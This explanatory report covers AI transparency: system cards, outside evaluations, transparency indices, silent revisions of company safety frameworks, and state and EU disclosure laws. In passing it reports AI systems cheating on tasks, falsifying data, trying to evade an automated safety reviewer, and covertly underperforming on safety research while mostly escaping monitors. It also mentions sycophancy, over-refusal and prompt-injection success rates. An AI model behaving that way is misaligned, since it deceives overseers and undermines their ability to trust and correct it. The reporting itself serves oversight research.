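OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) advises outside evaluators on what to report, and most of its advice works just as well for a company's own tests. It starts from the claim a test is meant to support. A test can estimate the most a model can do, measure how well safeguards hold up, or compare models under equal conditions, and a setup that suits one of these purposes may be wrong for another. Readers also need to know which version of the model the evaluators tested, what tools it had, how many attempts and how much computing it was allowed, and how the evaluators checked for distortions such as cheating.

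These details can change a result a great deal. The UK's AI Security Institute found that raising the limit on how much text models could work with from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) improved their performance in a hacking exercise by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, but lowered the estimate to about six hours after discounting the successes in which the model had cheated.

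OpenAI claims, for example, that Astra resists prompt injection better than Sol. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping that an AI agent will obey them. Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, tested both models on 1,810 such attacks. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

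| What a reader needs | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|
| Kind of claim | A comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Model version | A saved version of Astra with safeguards on, but no statement that it matches the released one |
| Tools | Coding, tool use and computer use, with no description of the software around the model |
| Number of attempts | 15 per scenario |
| Origin of the attacks | Gray Swan's attack contests in early 2026, up to April |
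| Threshold | None |
| Who ran the test | Gray Swan, in collaboration with OpenAI |
| Checks for distortion | None described for this test |

The number of attempts makes a big difference. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The results for 15 attempts imply that *p* is about 0.6% for Astra and 2.1% for Sol. At those rates, an attacker who tried 100 times would succeed about 45% of the time against Astra and 88% against Sol. The true figures are probably lower, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and attacks on the easy ones succeed within the first few attempts. Still, 8.5% clearly understates the risk from a persistent attacker.

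OpenAI also ran its own prompt injection test, which counts each query separately. Astra resisted the attacks 99.79% of the time. That is about one failure in 500, compared with one in 12 by Gray Swan's count, though both numbers may well be right.

The comparison with Sol seems sound, since both models faced the same attacks and the gap is large. But someone deciding whether to let Astra read their email needs to know if the remaining risk is acceptable, and the card gives no threshold for that. The attacks were also at least four months old when Astra came out, and an attacker who could study Astra would write new ones.

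OpenAI says it isn't trying to settle in its advice how outsiders should test for misalignment, because more work is needed on how the test setup affects the results. A claim that a model is well aligned is therefore harder to check than anything in the table above.

### Late, thin and missing cards

In the spring of 2025, some models came out before their system cards did. Nolan and Kahn (2025) report in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without one. A spokesperson told them on April 2 that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but there was still no card a week later. The spokesperson didn't answer their question about whether government institutes in the UK or the US had tested the model.

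Earlier that year, OpenAI had released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, and published the agent's system card weeks later. Meta did publish a safety report for its Llama 4 models, but critics complained that it was short and lacked detail. Nolan and Kahn don't quote an explanation from either company.

In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need a separate one. That is consistent with the wording of the 2023 White House commitments, which applied only to models more powerful overall than those already released. Google could hardly make the same argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had advertised as its most capable model yet.

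A system card published three weeks late can still help researchers, but by then customers have built the model into their products. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Nolan and Kahn that companies that can't keep even these basic promises were clearly releasing models too quickly.

By 2026 the largest developers were publishing system cards more promptly. Anthropic says that it publishes a card with each model release, and OpenAI published Astra's card on the day it released the model. California's SB 53 has since required developers of frontier models to publish at release. xAI was slower to change. According to Campsie and colleagues, Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, was its first model with an extensive card.

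The cards had also grown very long. The contents list of Anthropic's September card runs to page 210. Astra's card is a web page without page numbers, but Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index that Campsie and colleagues made to accompany their newsletter, lists it at 28,000 words. By the end of September, after OpenAI had added its appendices, the card had nearly a hundred figures. The system cards in Campsie and colleagues' collection average about 30,700 words, compared with about 21,600 for all 22 documents.

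### Why cards are hard to compare

Someone who read both September cards would still struggle to say which model is riskier. Both companies used a test of 322 questions about troubleshooting in a virology laboratory. Virologists get 22% of them right on average, and a model gets credit for a question only if it picks out every correct statement and no wrong ones. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, supplied the questions and also ran the test on Astra.

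| Model | Who ran the test | How refusals counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | No credit | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Full credit | 63.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Left out | 57.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Not stated for this score | 58% |

Astra scores higher than Mythos 5.1, lower or the same, depending on the row. Anthropic says that several of its scores on tests of this kind came from an earlier version of its model without safeguards, because the normal version refused too often. It had also just updated its copy of the test. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% on the old copy but trailed it by 55% to 59% on the new one. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful. If that is right, a gap of two or three points between different companies' models doesn't mean much either.

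On the same test, OpenAI also compares its models with an expert at roughly the 80th percentile, who scores 31%, while Anthropic compares its models with the average expert. The difference matters little now that the models score far above both, but it would have mattered a few model generations ago.

Two system cards can contain similar claims that can't be compared. Both companies call their newest model their most robust so far against prompt injection, but each is comparing it with its own earlier models, so neither claim helps a customer choose between the two.

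Campsie and colleagues found similar problems across the industry. Some system cards are mostly about capabilities, while others cover safety or the decision to release more fully, and the number of numerical tests ranges from a handful to dozens. The group tried to condense each model's documents into a summary the size of a Pokémon card, and its index now has 28 of these summaries, covering models from nine developers. They make the documents much easier to browse, but test results still aren't comparable if the companies ran the tests differently.

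Even the section headings vary between documents. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section names across the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, where many developers share their models. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 different names, and license information under eight. Most of the variety probably comes from the Hugging Face cards, which have many different authors, so the count may overstate how much the big companies' headings differ.

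They also scored 50 models on how completely their developers had documented them, using criteria based partly on EU law and on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard of what companies disclose. Three language models read web search results on each topic and voted on whether the information was detailed, superficial or absent. The gaps were largest in safety. Each model could earn 4 points for its documentation of deceptive behavior, and the 50 models together lost 148 of the possible 200. The models lost 124 out of 200 on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 on child safety.

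These scores depend more on coverage than on quality. In December 2025 the method scored xAI at about 80%, among the best developers, eight months before the company published what Campsie and colleagues consider its first extensive card. The automated readers also had only what the search found, so they may have marked some information as absent because it was hard to find, though a customer or regulator might well have missed it too.

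Mamirov and colleagues blame the inconsistency on competing standards, the cost of good documentation and companies' fear of giving away secrets. They propose a core of 20 to 30 fields that every developer of a high-impact model would fill in, in a machine-readable format. That would solve the problem of the 97 labels. It wouldn't help much with the virology test, because the companies use the same questions but run and score them differently. To make those results comparable, one outside group would have to test both models in the same way.

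### A card describes one moment

A system card can become inaccurate soon after release. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, a fault known as sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It later said that its usual tests and a trial with some users had looked good, but that a few expert testers had felt something was slightly off. It had no specific test for sycophancy before deployment. GPT-4o's system card dated from August 2024, so it described a version eight months older than the one people were using.

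In Astra's system card, OpenAI warns that its figures for older models "may reflect later versions" and differ from those published at launch. Tests also change. In early September, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get around an automated safety reviewer in 5% of runs. On September 22, after a small update to the test, it reported 7.3%.

Safeguards can change even faster. Anthropic corrected its card for Fable 5 on June 11, two days after publishing it. Most of the corrections were minor, such as changing figure labels from "Mythos" to "Fable". But Anthropic also rewrote its description of one set of safeguards, because it had replaced them with a version that hands some requests to an older model, and it deleted a footnote about models with the previous safeguards. Copies downloaded on June 9 were therefore out of date, though Anthropic listed the changes at the front of the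 new version instead of making them silently.

System cards also rely on earlier assessments that may later be revised. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, it judged the model partly by comparison with Fable 5, a more capable model overall that it had rated as a very low alignment risk. By September 1, it had raised that rating to low. The reasoning about Opus 5 may still hold, but someone who read only the July card wouldn't know that part of the basis for it had changed.

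OpenAI launched Astra in September as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", and its system card gave some support for the alignment claim. In a simulated research task, Apollo caught Astra falsifying data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research and very few in which it refused to help.

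Two months later, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reported that Astra did worse work on some safety research than on comparable work with a different purpose, and that Astra did not disclose this. Sol had shown essentially no such difference. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior.

The September tests could have been accurate and still missed this because they covered only a small range of situations. OpenAI had also found that Astra was very good at hiding deliberate underperformance when told to. On one set of questions, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of such cases for Astra but nearly all of them for Sol. If Astra ever tried this on its own, OpenAI wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The card included that warning from the start, deep in a section on monitoring, while the launch announcement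 called Astra the most aligned model in the world.

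## Measuring how much companies disclose

Someone who reads a single system card can't tell whether its developer is more or less open than others. Researchers have tried to find out by asking the same questions about many companies and counting the answers. They have measured how much companies publish about their models, how openly companies revise their safety frameworks, and how many of their promises to the White House they can show they kept.

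### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford and other universities launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about their most important foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model that people adapt to many uses. Each yes earns one point, so a company gets as much credit for publishing its terms of use as for publishing its risk tests.

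*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, has 34 questions about what went into a model, such as training data, labor, computing power and energy. Another 30 are about the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 are about what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company handles misuse. The questions include what the five largest sources of licensed training data were, and whether the company measured how much its training data overlapped with its tests, since a model may do well on test questions that appeared in its training data.

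The team asked 23 companies for reports answering all 100 questions, and seven agreed. For six more companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the team wrote the reports from published information, which an AI agent helped find. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 89% of them. Each company could then object or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

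| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 12 (Amazon) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, scored together) | 33 (Adept) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (xAI and Midjourney) |

The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), presents the December 2025 edition as current. That edition scored the models companies considered their flagships in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, so it does not cover models released in 2026.

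Companies were most secretive about what went into their models. IBM earned all 34 points in that group, Midjourney and Mistral earned none, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies see their computing power as a competitive advantage. Google told the team that exact computing figures could help competitors and people with bad intentions work out its methods. Anthropic answered 27 of the questions by saying that the information was proprietary.

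IBM even published its model's cost, about $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. But its score of 95 doesn't prove that a frontier developer could disclose as much with no greater sacrifice. IBM's model was small, and IBM sells to businesses, which want to know whether a supplier trained its model on pirated data. The companies whose models probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about it.

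Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, which help to sell a model. Only four published the results of risk tests at release, and none reported the overlap between its training data and its tests.

### How much of the fall was real

The average transparency score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but the researchers had changed both the set of companies and the questions, so the two averages are not directly comparable. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI announced the results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025), and its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeated that conclusion.

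The effect of changing the companies can be calculated from the published scores. Nine companies appear in both editions. Five others, which had a high average score of about 63, left after 2024, and four with an average of 21.5 joined in 2025.

| Reason for the change | Effect on the average |
|---|---|
| Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI and the BigCode group left | −2.6 points |
| The nine remaining companies went from 55.3 to 49.2 | −6.1 |
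| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined | −8.5 |
| Total | −17.2 |

About 11 of the 17 points therefore come from scoring different companies. The other six may come partly from the new questions. The team kept nine of the 100 questions unchanged, adapted 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. Many questions became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. A few became easier, since a company could now earn a point by saying that it lacked a figure and naming the supplier that had it.

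The way the team collected answers also changed. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral didn't in 2025, and a company's own report can include facts that no outsider could find. Without those two, the average fall is less than two points, but IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while the other five companies lost between two and 29.

Some companies did disclose less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs had reported training on 1.2 trillion tokens, then stopped giving a figure. Meta said it used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips for an earlier model, but for Llama 4 it gave only the chip type and total hours of use. These are good reasons to think that Meta, OpenAI and others became more secretive, but they aren't enough to conclude that transparency across the whole industry fell by 17 points.

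### Whether ranking made companies more open

Scores rose in 2024 even though the questions hadn't changed. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which added 14.2 points to the average score. During the scoring, AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2, the same model the researchers had scored six months earlier. The company gained 50 points, and a more open new model can't explain the gain. OpenAI was also scored on the same model as before and gained one point.

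The Index must have caused some of this, since companies were answering its researchers' questions. The researchers had only searched for public information in 2023, but in 2024 they asked companies directly. It's harder to say whether the ranking mattered as well as the questions. Companies ranked in 2023 scored only one point higher on average than newcomers, which suggests that the earlier ranking made little difference, though both groups knew that another was coming. Some companies said they took part because their customers had asked about transparency.

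Much of the new information also took little effort to disclose. The largest share concerned the people who label and write training data, and several companies simply stated that they had used no such workers. The results cover only the 14 companies that agreed to take part, out of 19 that the team contacted.

Stanford CRFM reports that the share of contacted companies agreeing to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company that declined said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the Index "likely contributes" to greater transparency. That seems right for 2024, but the effect depends on companies' voluntary participation.

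### What safety frameworks promise

One indicator measures whether a company publishes the thresholds at which it considers a risk too high, and seven of the 13 companies did in 2025. A company could earn that point every year while weakening its thresholds each time.

A safety framework also sets out how the company will respond when a model crosses a threshold. In its first framework, for example, Meta said it would rate a model "high" risk and not release it if the model would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe.

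Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI published a trial version that December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. The Korean company Naver and the US startup Magic followed that summer. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia published theirs in February 2025, around the time of the summit in France, and xAI published a draft.

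Companies have revised these documents often. By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine numbered versions, and xAI had published five. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version that could still be found and compared each company's revisions with its own account of what had changed. Some of the most important promises had become weaker:

| Company and date of revision | Earlier promise | Later promise | Did the company announce the change? |
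|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pause training or delay release if safety measures fall behind | Act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A threshold for AI progress speeding up, with doubling as an example | The same threshold without a number | Partly: it said it had "sharpened" its definitions |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause training of a comparably capable model until security is strong enough | Delay as needed if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors | Yes |
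| Meta, April 2026 | Don't release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Yes |
| xAI, June 2026 | A dishonesty rate below one half on a test called MASK | A general standard for acceptable risk | It published no account |

A company may have good reason to weaken a promise, such as finding that a threshold made no sense or that a test measured the wrong thing. Anthropic explained at length in 2026 that it wanted commitments it could realistically keep on its own, and that other measures would need the whole industry. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Readers can dispute both decisions because the companies announced them.

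### Counting changes that nobody announced

Zhu broke the frameworks into individual commitments and traced 710 of them across 12 revisions by seven companies. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company will disclose, or what happens as a result. Rewording and renumbering didn't count.

Zhu then looked for each material change in the company's changelog, announcement or other account of the revision. A change was *announced* if someone reading only that account would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was *partially announced* if the account mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it was *silent*. If *M* is the number of material changes, *P* the number partially announced and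 *S* the number silent, there are two possible rates:

Strict silent revision rate = (*S* + *P*) ÷ *M*

Lenient silent revision rate = *S* ÷ *M*

Suppose a company makes ten material changes. Its changelog clearly describes four, leaves out three, and covers the other three with the line "we updated our rules on outside testing", which omits that outside testing is now optional. The strict rate is (3 + 3) ÷ 10, or 60%, and the lenient rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%.

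Companies gave an account of what changed for eight revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Of these changes, 64% counted as silent under the strict measure and 30% under the lenient one. The strict rate ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's latest revision to 86% for Microsoft's. These figures exclude xAI, which gave no account of any of its four revisions. Counting all 88 of xAI's changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71%.

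A long explanation didn't improve disclosure much. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision ran to more than 14,000 words, yet by the strict measure it did not disclose 58 of the 86 material changes. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Accounts with more separate items tended to do better, though eight revisions are too few to be sure.

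Zhu also found that 75% of traced changes weakened or removed a commitment or moved it to another document. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them Meta's. Including them lowers the share to just under half. Zhu counted commitments that became stronger in one way and weaker in another as weaker, but leaving these out only lowers the 75% to 70%. The frameworks therefore grew while becoming looser in many places.

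Companies seem to mention weakened and strengthened commitments about equally often, but are less likely to say clearly that a commitment has become weaker. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Zhu doesn't claim that companies are vague about weakenings on purpose. The people who write a changelog may just be thinking about the improvements they worked on.

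These numbers depend heavily on AI. Anthropic's model Claude did the first round of coding. Zhu checked 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45. Claude models also did the later reliability checks, so no other person coded the documents independently. Zhu designed the coding rules and made the final decisions. Claude was also coding documents from its own maker, whose two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes.

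Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 entries. They agreed almost perfectly with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on which ones the company had announced. Agreement on announcements was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which is just below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The lenient rate is the least reliable result, because it fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu reviewed disputed entries, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

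Zhu argues that companies should have to list every material change to their frameworks and say whether it strengthens or weakens them. California and the EU already require companies to explain changes to a framework, but a company can do this in general terms and leave readers to find the changes. An outside auditor who has only the current version would then treat each weakened promise as the original standard.

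Anthropic already does part of this voluntarily. It has published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for five of its revisions, though not for the large one in February 2026. Zhu traced one redlined revision in full and found all five material changes marked. Without the redline, two of the five would have counted as silent under the strict measure. But readers can miss an important change among the spelling corrections in a redline, and the markings don't show whether a commitment became stronger or weaker. A list would solve both problems, and the close agreement about which changes were material suggests that companies could write one fairly consistently.

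Readers would also need the old versions to check what changed. Anthropic has a separate compliance document with a changelog covering four versions, but the company had withdrawn the first three by the time Zhu looked for them, so nobody outside could check the changelog. Companies have also replaced files without changing the version number. Meta had done this by late March 2025 with a framework published in February, and the new text no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones already available.

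### Promises to the White House

The 2023 White House commitments allow a different kind of test because many companies signed the same text. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

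The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it signed a year after the first companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to what the commitments required.

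The results varied widely by subject. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. They did best on labeling AI-generated images and audio, at 92%, but half the companies made no models that generate either and got the points automatically.

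The wording of the commitments made scoring difficult. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children", which could mean blocking abusive images or keeping young children away from chatbots. The two researchers agreed on 76% of the scores, compared with 89% for the 2025 Index.

Six companies appear in both this study and the 2025 Index, and their order is very different:

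| Company | White House commitments | Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 35 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 46 |
| Google | 77% | 41 |
| Amazon | 67% | 39 |
| Meta | 67% | 31 |
| IBM | 53% | 95 |

IBM is far ahead on the Index but last on the White House measure, largely because the two cover different topics. The White House asked about attacks on models, security and safety research, where the big frontier developers have large teams. The Index gives a third of its points for information about data, computing and other resources, which those developers keep secret. The measures also date from different times, but that can't explain a gap this large. How transparent a company appears therefore depends on which topics are measured.

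### What earns a point

A low score may only mean that a company kept its work private. Just one of the eight White House commitments required companies to report anything to the public, so a company with excellent security could score zero for protecting its model weights. The Index later found that eight of its 13 companies described their protections against theft. Some did so for the first time because the researchers asked, and their security may not have changed.

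A high score may reveal little about a company's conduct. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited any constructive step, even when the company's other actions worked against it. They also had no measure of what companies did before July 2023, so the scores can't show whether the commitments changed anything.

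The Index has the same weakness, and a company can prepare for its questions. IBM formatted almost all its answers like the researchers' examples, which made the answers easy to score. The answers may all be true, but the researchers did not inspect IBM's data or computers to check.

Companies can earn a point for publishing test results even if the results are wrong. The GPT-6 Astra health scores that OpenAI later corrected would have counted as much as accurate ones on an indicator for publishing capability tests at release. An outsider would usually have to rerun the test to catch such a mistake, and in 2025 only AI21 Labs and IBM had published the code and instructions needed to repeat their capability tests.

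## Laws that require disclosure

Companies that disclose voluntarily choose what to publish and when. Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that limit this choice for developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and parts of Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act start the same day. The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce those rules until August 2, 2026.

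| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits | August 2025 |
| Main enforcer | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services | Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
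| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |

The New York fines are the ones Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed the original bill in December 2025. The Illinois figures come from the law firm Latham & Watkins.

### Which companies and models the laws cover

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. This total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Any company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the demanding duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

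New York originally planned to cover only models that also cost more than $100 million in computing to train, but the final version uses California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois's law is very similar in scope, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The EU sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, regardless of revenue. It presumes that models above that threshold pose "systemic risk" and applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to them.

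Computing power is a crude measure of danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded California's limit and that the latest ones from the Chinese company DeepSeek did not. US government tests had found that DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack, and their safeguards much easier to bypass, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. As training becomes more efficient, a developer could also make a more dangerous model with less computing power.

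By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. The department can't change them itself, so any correction has to wait for the Legislature. The EU is more flexible because the Commission can designate a model below the limit as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

Outsiders may also struggle to tell which models a law covers, because developers often keep secret how much computing power they use. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a definition applies, but it doesn't require the developer to publish that amount.

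### What California requires

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework." The framework must describe, among other things, the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles risks from internal deployment. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

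The company must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

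Under SB 53, a limited preview for customers is a release, but access for outside testers and internal deployment are not. A launch like Claude Mythos Preview's in April 2026 therefore requires a report on the day the preview begins, but the six weeks of use by Anthropic's staff before then would not have required one. A large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The office must keep the summaries confidential, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

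These assessments only have to cover catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A company could comply with SB 53 without publishing anything about election manipulation, copyright or child safety.

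A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) lists redactions for trade secrets among the concessions that weakened the bill after technology companies lobbied. The state doesn't automatically receive the unredacted version, so someone there has to suspect a problem and ask for it.

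SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company can owe up to $1 million for failing to publish required documents, making a false statement, failing to report a serious incident, or not following its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

These fines are small for the companies involved. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would cost the same company about $300 million.

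### "Trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned, set out the reasoning behind SB 53 under the slogan "trust but verify". Companies know the most about their models, so the state lets them choose how to manage the risks but makes them disclose what they do. Government bodies can then check these disclosures.

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes the problem that disclosure laws are meant to solve as an evidence dilemma. This is essentially the Collingridge dilemma, in which lawmakers risk acting too early or too late. A disclosure law lets them act now and produces evidence that helps them decide later whether to tighten or loosen the rules.

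Critics object that companies end up writing their own standards. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, so companies can comply whether their thresholds are cautious or reckless. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that this is an advantage, because companies can experiment and the state can base later rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. Companies also can't ignore their frameworks as easily as voluntary promises, because violating a framework is now illegal.

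That last provision could backfire, because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, and companies' lawyers now have a reason to prefer vague ones. Companies had already weakened many of their commitments, often without saying so clearly, and SB 53 still lets them do this if they publish the new text with a justification.

Much depends on how California carries out the law. Singer and colleagues identify several choices that officials face early on:

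- which companies the law should cover
- how detailed their safety frameworks should be
- how the state should sort the information it receives about incidents

A very general framework gives an investigator little to enforce, but a very detailed one may be out of date by the next model. Sorting reports matters because a small office could easily miss an alarming one among hundreds of routine ones. The group also wants California to expand its evaluation capacity, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

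Several contributors have since taken jobs with the state or with AI companies it regulates. One writer is now at the Office of Emergency Services, another is at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. They know the subject well, but some of them now have a stake in how strictly California applies the law.

So far, California relies more on trusting AI companies' disclosures than on verifying them. SB 53 doesn't require audits or give any agency the right to test a model. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas, but a company can contest them or delay its answers.

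### New York and Illinois

New York's law initially differed from California's SB 53. In a memorandum on signing the first version, Hochul objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Amendments she signed on March 27, 2026, brought the law into line with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). As in California, large developers must publish and follow safety frameworks. Developers will also have to file disclosures with the state, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

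Unlike California, New York also gives an agency broad power to write further rules. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will do this work. The department could, for example, specify how much detail a disclosure needs without waiting for the legislature to pass another bill.

Illinois went further by requiring outside audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance with the law's requirements for safety frameworks. The auditor gets everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists a disclosure to the state and protections for whistleblowers among the duties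 that begin earlier, in 2027.

Companies with customers nationwide dislike having to follow a different law in each state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state laws as an emerging patchwork, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have created "essentially a national framework" without Congress.

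The second description seems closer for now, because a developer can use mostly the same framework and system card in all three states. That could change if New York's regulator writes rules that California doesn't have, or if other states copy the law and add requirements, as Illinois did with audits. A federal law could also override all of them. Under its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, and California may accept an equivalent federal incident report instead of its own.

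### The European Union's rules

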